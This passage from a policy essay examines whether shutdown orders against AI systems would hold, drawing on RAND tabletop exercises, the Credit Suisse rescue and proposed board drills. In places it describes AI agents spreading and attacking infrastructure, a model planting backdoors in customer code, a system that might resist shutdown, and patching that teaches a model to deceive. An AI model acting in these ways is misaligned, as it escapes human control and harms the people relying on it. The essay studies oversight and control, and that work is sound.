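The RAND Corporation's exercises come closer to testing a stop. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour scenario in which the players act as the US president's senior national security advisers. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later, the advisers learn that the attackers are AI agents, which are now spreading worldwide and taking over factories. Of the 50 players across the four runs, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts.

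In every run, the players wanted to switch off infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They had no list of what to unplug first. They would also have needed help from the companies that made and ran the machines, some of them abroad. And they wanted to know how much economic damage their emergency measures would do.

Their doubts were reasonable. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to a runaway AI system quickly. Even if officials managed it, backup generators might keep the system running, as on-site power did at data centres when their grid connections failed in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

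In 2026 RAND's European branch ran a scenario with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers whose government had publicly funded the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report that acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and accepting political and economic damage, because the developer was a national asset. The ministers also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. Without agreed thresholds, they spent time debating whether they were in a crisis.

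This scenario is more useful here than the American one because it gave the players a reason not to order a stop. But all the officials played ministers, and none of them played the developer, who could have phoned the newspapers and threatened to move to another country.

Girven counted 52 runs of nine such scenarios at RAND in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. Other organisations have tried similar scenarios. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on a day of discussions that the Canadian think tank held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise in which ambiguous intelligence suggested that a leading AI lab might have lost control of a system. None of these exercises appears to have included a team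 whose task was to get a stop reversed.

In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reports that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere are also privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that cut off banking or water. They assume that Democrats in Congress would move fast to shut AI down, and their planning is mainly about educating members of Congress beforehand. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, which it doesn't treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The companies most likely to receive a shutdown order are therefore preparing for the politics around one, while the officials who might give it have mostly practised among themselves.

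### The plan for Credit Suisse

Bank regulators have prepared for their version of a stop far more thoroughly than anyone in AI has. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments gave them the power to "resolve" a failing bank. The regulator takes charge over a weekend, wipes out the shareholders, and turns some of the bank's debt into new capital so that the bank can open on Monday without a public rescue. Swiss and foreign officials spent years planning how to do this to Credit Suisse, one of the world's thirty or so most important banks.

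In March 2023 customers were withdrawing money so fast that Credit Suisse could not go on alone. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had prepared a plan for its resolution, but on Sunday 19 March the government announced that its larger rival, UBS, would buy it for 3 billion Swiss francs. The government used emergency powers to complete the deal without a shareholder vote and promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that following the plan would have been legal but would have done considerable economic damage.

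The official reviews differ more in emphasis than in substance. In October 2023 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators worldwide, concluded that the planning had given Swiss officials a resolution they could have carried out, and asked why they hadn't chosen it. It thought the international approach was sound but wanted work on several obstacles, including the difficulty of converting debt held by American investors without breaking US securities law. That December FINMA asked, in its own review, for stronger powers, such as the right to fine banks. In December 2024 a Swiss parliamentary inquiry blamed Credit Suisse's managers for the crisis and credited the authorities with preventing a worldwide one. It criticised FINMA for easing the bank's capital requirements years earlier, and the government for being slow to create a public source of emergency loans.

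Nobody gave the order, so this was not a collapse. It may not have been a mistake either. Silicon Valley Bank had failed in the United States nine days earlier, and no country had ever resolved a bank as large and international as Credit Suisse. That August, UBS gave up the government's guarantee without having claimed on it. But Switzerland couldn't make the same choice if UBS failed, because it has no other bank big enough to buy it.

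The planners had worked out how to carry out a resolution, but the decision depended on whether ministers would prefer it to the other options available that weekend. An exercise can test that only if the real decision-makers attend and someone offers them an easier way out. Getting them to attend is possible, as in October 2014, when the American and British finance ministers and central bank heads met in Washington to talk through the failure of a large international bank.

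### A 72-hour exercise for a board

An AI developer could test its board in a similar way over a weekend, without touching a live model. The directors would play themselves, since stand-ins would not have their friendships or fears. They would agree to an exercise sometime in the next three months without knowing the date.

In the exercise, the head of safety calls an urgent meeting at 9 a.m. on a Friday. Testers have found that the company's flagship model occasionally leaves a backdoor in the software it writes for customers. They have confirmed 14 cases in 200,000 samples and don't know the cause. The directors have four hours to decide whether to suspend the model and, if they do, to write down the conditions for bringing it back. If they don't suspend it, the organisers record that and continue as though the directors had, so that the rest of the weekend isn't wasted.

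The organisers toss a coin beforehand to decide whether the danger is serious, and the evidence that arrives later depends on the result. If the danger were always serious, directors would soon learn that the right answer in an exercise is to hold out.

Five teams respond to the order:

- **Staff.** Twenty employees from across the company decide privately whether to sign a letter demanding the model's return, and can see a running count of signatures. Each has a card stating what she stands to gain or lose.
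- **Investors.** They control the next round of funding.
- **The cloud supplier.** It runs the servers, and has a contract that requires the developer to keep paying for them.
- **A rival employer.** It has a large hiring budget.
- **The government.** Two officials from different departments want different things.

Former executives, recruiters and civil servants should play the outside teams, because they know what people in those jobs would offer. The organisers give each team a goal and let it invent its own tactics, but make sure the board faces at least the following pressures.

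| Hour | What happens | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | The chief executive asks for a week to investigate first | Whether the board gives the order |
| 4–8 | The cloud supplier wants proof of authority before disconnecting anything | Whether others obey |
| 12 | The staff letter appears, and a hospital reports that its backup has failed | Whether the board can explain itself and make a narrow exception |
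| 24 | The rival offers every employee a job at the same pay | Whether signatures jump |
| 36 | The chief executive proposes restoring the model with an untested filter | Whether the board accepts an easier way out |
| 48 | Investors offer new money if the model returns by Monday, and threaten to sue the directors if it doesn't | Whether money or personal risk changes votes |
| 60 | One official wants the model back for national security, and the other wants it kept off | Whether the board can handle a divided government |
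| 72 | The directors take a final vote | Whether the stop lasted |

In the second stage, engineers halt a copy of the system. Feldgoise and colleagues think any shutdown order raises certain questions, including which measure would be least disruptive, who controls it, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. The engineers have to answer these questions. They should also ring the supplier's real emergency number to see whether anyone answers. Every message needs a label marking it as an exercise, because a leaked memo about a suspended flagship model could move the share price.

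#### Scoring the retreat

Every six hours, and after each new offer or threat, each director states in a secret ballot whether she would keep the model off and how likely she thinks it is that the danger is serious. Suppose that between hours 24 and 48 support for the stop falls from six of the seven directors to three, while the average estimate stays near 60 per cent. The directors are as worried as before, so pressure has changed their votes, and the ballots show which offer or threat did it. If the estimate had instead dropped to 5 per cent because engineers had traced the fault, lifting the stop would count as a success.

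The organisers should also score it as an error if the board keeps a harmless model off after its own conditions for restarting have been met. After the exercise, they ask each director privately whether she would order a stop again on the same evidence, since losing the willingness to do so is part of what makes a reversal a collapse.

Varying the exercise could help separate causes that occurred together at OpenAI in 2023. Some boards could face every pressure in the table, and others every pressure except the job offer. Suppose six of the eight boards that face the offer retreat, and two of the eight that don't. If the offer made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Even sixteen exercises would therefore give only moderate evidence. No developer has sixteen boards, so companies would need to share their results.

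### Small stops of real services

Tabletop exercises don't interrupt any customer's service, so a developer also needs live drills that shut down a real system. It could start by switching off an old model that few people use for ten minutes, then for an hour and a day in later drills. Customers would know the month but not the date, and the developer would exempt any use where an interruption could hurt someone. A director should give the order herself, and service should resume only when a named person confirms that the agreed conditions are met. The most useful result may be a record of who asked for an exception, whom they called, and whether anyone quietly reconnected an important client.

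Google's engineers have done something like this with Chubby, an internal service that many of the company's other systems rely on. Chubby failed so rarely that teams built products that couldn't work without it. The engineers therefore began taking it down deliberately in any quarter when it had not failed enough on its own, and teams had to prepare for its absence. This addresses, in a small way, the flood-plain problem Kydland and Prescott described, because customers who expect occasional outages have a reason to keep a fallback.

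OpenAI has carried out larger stops in response to a real incident. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's response after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could safely resume. It also halted reinforcement learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI acknowledged great cost and delays to its research.

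That is good evidence that a leading developer can stop expensive work and set conditions for resuming it. It is weaker evidence that a developer could carry out a contested stop, because the company's own leaders chose this stop and customers were not losing a product they already used.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alerts also addresses hesitation, because a team that can't decide whether an alert is false is expected to pause the activity, whereas a pilot who can't decide ends up landing. People still have to carry out the pause, though. OpenAI could test them by planting a convincing alert in a minor research run and checking what they have done after 30 minutes.

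Drills that switch off a minor service can't replace the 72-hour exercise, because they will never prompt a rival to make a mass job offer. They do let a board build a record of ordering stops and seeing them through.

### Objections to drills

Players know that they won't lose their jobs over an exercise. The Financial Times' *Nato narrowly beats Russia-style enemy in cyber attack simulation* quotes an expert named Fotescu making a similar point about a military exercise. In a real war, he said, "things are very emotional", which a practice scenario doesn't reproduce. A board that holds out for 72 simulated hours is therefore weak evidence that it would hold out in a real crisis. Giving in is more informative, because a director who gives in to an imaginary lawsuit would probably give in to a real one, although she might also fight harder if the danger were real. Organisers could add modest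 real stakes by paying the staff players more for ending up on the winning side, or by reporting the directors' votes to whoever appoints them.

Exercises could also reveal weaknesses for opponents to exploit. Much of this is already public, since anyone who followed the events at OpenAI knows what a job offer to the whole staff can do. The name of the director who wavers first when investors threaten to sue is more sensitive. The organisers should tell that director privately and leave the name out of the written report. They should also keep the detailed results off any computer that the company's AI agents can read, because a system that resisted shutdown could use them too.

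A failed drill might weaken the power. In the earlier example, a real retreat cut the chance that a board was firm from 50 to 11 per cent. A drill should do less damage because it is a less reliable test of firmness. If firm boards retreat in 40 per cent of drills and weak ones in 80 per cent, one public failure lowers the chance that the board is firm from 50 to 33 per cent, which is still enough to encourage a revolt.

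A company could keep its failures secret, but if it published only successes, people would soon take silence as a sign of failure. Regulators who rely on a board to halt a dangerous model also need to know if it probably wouldn't do so. The company would do better to fix what went wrong and run another drill. With the same numbers, passing the second drill would raise the chance that the board is firm to 60 per cent, higher than before the first drill.

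## Measures meant to make a stop hold

If a 72-hour exercise shows that a board gives way once a rival offers the staff jobs, changing what people gain by resisting a stop would be more reliable than having the directors resolve to be braver next time. Six measures might do that. Hardly anyone has tried them on AI, so most of the evidence comes from other fields or from stops that went ahead without them.

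### Steps short of a shutdown

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argue that people seldom believe a threat when the only penalty behind it is extreme. If a broadcasting regulator's one effective power is to take a television station off the air, it can't use that power for ordinary offences for political reasons, and the station knows this. They compare such a regulator to a country with nuclear weapons but no conventional forces. They also note that juries who think a sentence is too harsh may refuse to convict.

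They propose an enforcement pyramid. In their example, the regulator begins with persuasion and a warning letter, then moves on to civil fines, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally the permanent loss of a licence. Most cases should end near the bottom, and a firm that starts to cooperate gets gentler treatment. The pyramid also makes stalling less attractive. Firms often haggle over a rule they could afford to obey, because haggling delays the cost and may win concessions, but it is no longer worthwhile if the penalties rise in the meantime.

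In the earlier ferry example, tying up all four ships was worth 4 to the safety director, but she would lose 6 by holding out against the captains, so she retreated. Suppose she ties up only the ship with the worst seals. That might be worth 2 to her, and she might lose 2 by holding out. Holding out then gives her a net 0, which is better than the −1 she gets by retreating, so the captains obey.

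The evidence for the pyramid is suggestive at best. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, one group had enormous powers, such as halting production on an oil rig, but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns" and suggest that having these powers made gentle methods work. But a regulator that had grown too friendly with its industry would also leave its powers unused, and they admit that they can't tell from their data which agencies were effective. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite also wonders how far a regulator could get by bluffing. The *responsive regulation* page of his website lists later studies that support the theory, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime. An AI shutdown differs because the company may have broken no law.

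After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, War on the Rocks complained that the United States had only blunt tools for dangerous models, not proportionate remedies. Anthropic had let an informal 90-minute deadline pass, which would make sense if it doubted the threat. But it obeyed the formal order that evening, so a drastic power can work without lesser ones if whoever holds it is prepared to use it.

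Escalating step by step also takes time, and a warning letter to the owner would be too slow if an AI agent were spreading through hospital networks. The holder can start at a higher step, because even the least disruptive measure that works on an escaped agent may be severe.

### Stops that need no order

Perez describes proposals for AI chips that would work only while someone kept renewing their authorisation. An official under pressure could no longer leave a system running by doing nothing. Opponents of a stop would have to persuade someone to sign a renewal, and that person might have to answer for it later. An automatic trigger, such as a test score at which a model goes offline, also means there is no order for opponents to block. Ayres and Braithwaite compare punishment without discretion to an army that burns the bridges behind it so that the enemy knows the army can't retreat.

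Automatic rules did poorly in the cases described earlier. Europe's automatic fine only moved the decision to the European Commission, which then backed down, and China's circuit breaker failed partly because of the magnet effect. Perez warns that permissions that lapse would likewise depend on who decides whether to renew them and on what evidence. If developers supplied all the evidence, renewal could become a formality.

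Permissions can also lapse by accident. If 100 data centres each needed a monthly renewal, and one renewal in 1,000 failed because of a clerical error or a lost connection, there would be about 1.2 accidental shutdowns a year. Weekly renewals would raise that to about 5. A grace period would prevent most of these shutdowns, but it would also let a dangerous system run for a few more days. Lapsing permissions therefore protect better against officials who keep putting off a decision than against a sudden emergency, which still requires someone who can order a halt.

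### Reasons ready for publication

An employee who thinks a stop is pointless has more to gain from reversing it than one who thinks the model might hurt people. Suppose she would gain 1 from a successful revolt and lose 0.25 from a failed one. She then joins if she thinks the chance of success is above 20 per cent. If the board's evidence halves what she would gain, her threshold rises to 0.25/0.75, or 33 per cent. She also knows her colleagues have read the same evidence, so she may expect fewer of them to join.

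OpenAI's board had a 52-page memo in 2023 but published none of it, and the staff rebelled. The US Interior Department gave better reasons for its second drilling moratorium than for its first, and the second stayed in force until the department lifted it. But the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic gave no specifics and still held. Published reasons probably matter most when the holder of a stop authority needs people's cooperation and can't punish them for refusing.

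Publishing some evidence could show attackers how to get past a model's safeguards. Whoever holds that evidence could instead publish a summary and let a small panel see the rest within days. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles safety disagreements with its staff. Three people review the case, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can stay anonymous by sending a representative, and can appeal. A company challenging a stop could have a similar hearing.

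Evidence is also more convincing if someone independent gathered it before the dispute. Dario Amodei wants outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and the right to publish. Anthropic has committed to this and OpenAI has followed, but Perez points out that the arrangement would rest on contracts, not law. A company might therefore be able to end it just when the findings became awkward.

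### Making it cheaper to comply

Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going whenever someone interrupts the AI they use, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. He finds no existing law that requires this. A hospital that could still treat emergencies would have less reason to demand the model back. OpenAI's second withdrawal of GPT-4o, which held after most users had moved to other models, fits this reasoning, though the lawsuits over the model may also have helped. Perez also wants the regulator to be able to work without the systems it may order stopped.

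Employees may also need a pay guarantee, which would reduce what they gain by getting the stop reversed. If it cuts that gain from 1 to 0.25, and they still lose 0.25 if the revolt fails, the chance of success they must expect before joining rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Guaranteeing three months' pay to 1,000 people who earn $400,000 a year would cost $100 million, which a large developer could afford. But the guarantee wouldn't protect the value of their shares, which was probably the bigger worry at OpenAI in 2023.

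A developer that expected full compensation for a stop would have less reason to avoid the danger, like the people who build on the flood plain in Kydland and Prescott's example. A government could reduce this problem by paying workers and customers but not owners, and by paying the company only if a review found that the order had no good grounds. Officials might then hesitate to order a stop for fear of the bill. Paying from a central fund instead of the agency's own budget would reduce that fear, but officials would still be embarrassed if the review went against them.

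### Promises made beforehand

Microsoft's job offer in November 2023 made it safer for OpenAI's staff to revolt. Suppose Microsoft had promised beforehand not to make such an offer during a dispute over OpenAI's leadership. If the gain from a successful revolt, b, is 1, and the promise raises the loss from a failed one, c, from 0.25 to 1, the earlier formula, c/(b + c), gives a higher threshold for joining. An employee would need to believe the revolt had a 50 per cent chance of success, up from 20 per cent.

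The last column of the table uses the global-games cutoff, b/(b + c), which is the share of staff that a board must be able to lose if it is to survive.

| Situation | b | c | Belief needed to join | Share the board must be able to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival offers everyone a job | 1 | 0.25 | 20% | 80% |
| Rival has promised not to | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Rival offers jobs, but the board guarantees pay | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
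| Both promise and guarantee | 0.25 | 1 | 80% | 20% |

The numbers are invented, but the model does suggest that two modest measures together could protect a fairly weak board.

Suppliers could also promise in advance to help with a stop. Perez wants a plan, agreed before an AI agent goes into use, that binds everyone whose help a stop would need. The EU's AI Act already requires the maker of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers about information and technical access, but not about their duties to each other in a shutdown. A cloud company could promise to disconnect named machines within an hour of a verified order, and to suspend the developer's payments while the machines were off. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if companies don't act voluntarily, the realistic way to cut an AI system's power is through the courts, so consent obtained in advance could save a great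 deal of time.

Promises meant to make a stop hold need to be specific. OpenAI's investors had signed agreements that put the company's mission ahead of their returns, but several of them campaigned for Altman. A promise to respect the mission did not specify which side they should take. A promise not to offer jobs to the whole staff for thirty days would be much harder to misread.

It might also be illegal. American competition law generally forbids employers to agree not to hire each other's workers, because such agreements hold down pay and trap people in jobs they want to leave. A short promise by one investor that left individuals free to apply for jobs would be easier to defend, though a court might still reject it. The promise also wouldn't bind other employers, such as Google, which could have hired OpenAI's staff in 2023 too. A promise from one rival would therefore raise c by less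 than the table assumes.

### Conditions for starting again

A company given a list of repairs can make them instead of fighting the order, as Boeing could during the 737 MAX grounding. Perez notes that the Anthropic case followed a similar course, although no law required it. He wants every emergency order to state the conditions for restarting and name who may certify that the company has met them.

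On the first day of a stop, nobody may know what a repair would look like. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a safety case before training resumed, but accepts that nobody may yet be able to write a watertight one for a very advanced model. A condition the company can't meet turns a pause into a ban, which gives the company a strong reason to fight it. The holder of the stop authority could instead start by requiring the company to learn something, such as the cause of the fault, and set a date for publishing the next condition.

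Conditions also need to measure the danger itself. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty attempts to patch bad behaviour can teach a model to deceive. If the condition were a clean result on 1,000 known tests, engineers could train the model until it passed them, and it might still be dangerous in situations the tests didn't cover. Tests run by an outside tester, which the developer had never seen, would be harder to pass by accident or by cheating.

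### Letting any engineer stop the run

None of the six measures specifies how many people should be able to order a stop. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a future in which the US government runs a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run at once, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The person who called the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour. If the threat seemed credible, the project's board and a senior government official would be told within several more hours. The board would make the final decision on whether to extend the pause or resume training.

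Every order to halt would go through one contact, a role that senior staff would take in turns. While on duty, this person would have no dealings with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The president could order a halt too, but only through the same person, because the data centre would have no outside connection that could carry a shutdown signal. Using a single contact makes impostors easier to catch, but the arrangement fails if that person doesn't answer the phone.

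Toyota lets anyone on its production lines pull a cord that stops the line. Giving many people this power helps because only one of them has to act. If five engineers notice a real danger and each has a 30 per cent chance of halting the run, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. If each also has a 1 per cent chance of halting a safe run by mistake, the chance of a false alarm is about 5 per cent. But these figures assume that the engineers decide independently. The riders who walked past the trapped man at Davis station may each have taken the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

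Someone could also use the power to halt a run for sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, which safety officers would have to review quickly. She prefers an immediate halt as the more cautious choice, because nobody can rule out a system becoming uncontrollable within hours or even minutes. A saboteur could also delay the project by only an hour before someone senior had to approve a longer halt. Her preference seems right for a training run, where losing an hour does little harm, but it would be a poor rule for a model that hospitals were using.

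Her proposal requires approval to extend a pause and a safety case to resume, so it isn't clear what happens if the hour passes and nobody senior decides. If the run restarts automatically, a manager can defeat every halt by not answering. It would be safer to keep the run paused until someone signs a decision either way.

Staff who call a stop also need protection from punishment. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld workers' right to refuse a job that they reasonably fear could kill or seriously injure them. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that this protects someone who refuses to do their own work but not someone who halts everybody else's, so the project would need its own rule.

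### When the stop is the mistake

Most of these measures help a holder who is wrong to stop as much as one who is right. A board that dismissed its chief executive for exposing fraud would also benefit from a pay guarantee and a rival's promise not to hire. An official who controlled the renewal of chip permissions could withhold one to punish a company for criticising the government. Only published evidence, independent review and conditions for restarting help a justified stop more than an unjustified one, so a holder who adopts the other measures should have to adopt these too.

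Little public evidence supported the June order, so the risk isn't remote. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the US government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal standard for using it.

A ban on reversing stops keeps the mistaken ones in place too, so it does well only if the holder of the stop authority is nearly always right. Suppose that of 100 stops, 60 are justified and 40 are mistakes. If pressure reverses half of each kind, 30 good stops end early and 20 bad ones remain, for a total of 50 wrong outcomes. If nobody can reverse a stop, all 40 bad ones remain. If a review reaches the right answer four times in five, 12 good stops end early and 8 bad ones remain, for a total of 20. If only 30 of the 100 stops were justified, irreversible stops would produce 70 wrong outcomes, while the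 review would still produce 20. These counts treat all errors as equally bad, which they aren't. Irreversible stops would also attract people who wanted to misuse them.

Perez notes that the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies that receive a stop order to preserve the model's weights and operating records. Without the weights, a company that won its appeal might be unable to restart the model. Nobody could determine whether the danger had been real without the records. He adds that railways can fine passengers who use an emergency control without reasonable cause. A similar penalty for AI should cover only bad faith, because people already hesitate too much to use existing stops.

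Perez would also make each emergency order expire after a short time unless officials showed again that it was necessary. This protects companies from an official who forgets about them. But it also lets an official under pressure end a stop by doing nothing, whereas doing nothing when a permission lapses leaves the stop in place. Which default is better depends on which mistake would be worse. For a possible catastrophe, the system should stay off until someone shows that it is safe enough, while for a lesser danger, the order should end unless someone shows that it is still needed. In both cases a named person should have to publish a decision before the deadline, so that the outcome isn't decided by default.

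Critics disagree about whether better rules would be enough. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes a mandatory switch altogether, and anyone who shares that view should want shutdown orders to be easy to defeat. Clearer triggers and a named holder would partly address Klaassen and Frazier's complaint that proposals are vague. An article in War on the Rocks calls for Congress to create an agency to review the security of AI models. An agency could build the expertise and record of past decisions that the Commerce Department lacked in June, though its officials would still face the same companies and phone calls.

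Supporters of strong stop powers disagree about how much discretion officials should have. Kydland and Prescott argue for binding rules, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite want officials to adapt to each company's behaviour, and warn that punishment without discretion makes regulation inflexible and hostile. The two positions conflict less over AI than they seem to. A fixed rule could require a pause whenever a model crossed a tested threshold, when an official is most likely to back down, and officials could then decide how much to restrict and for how long.
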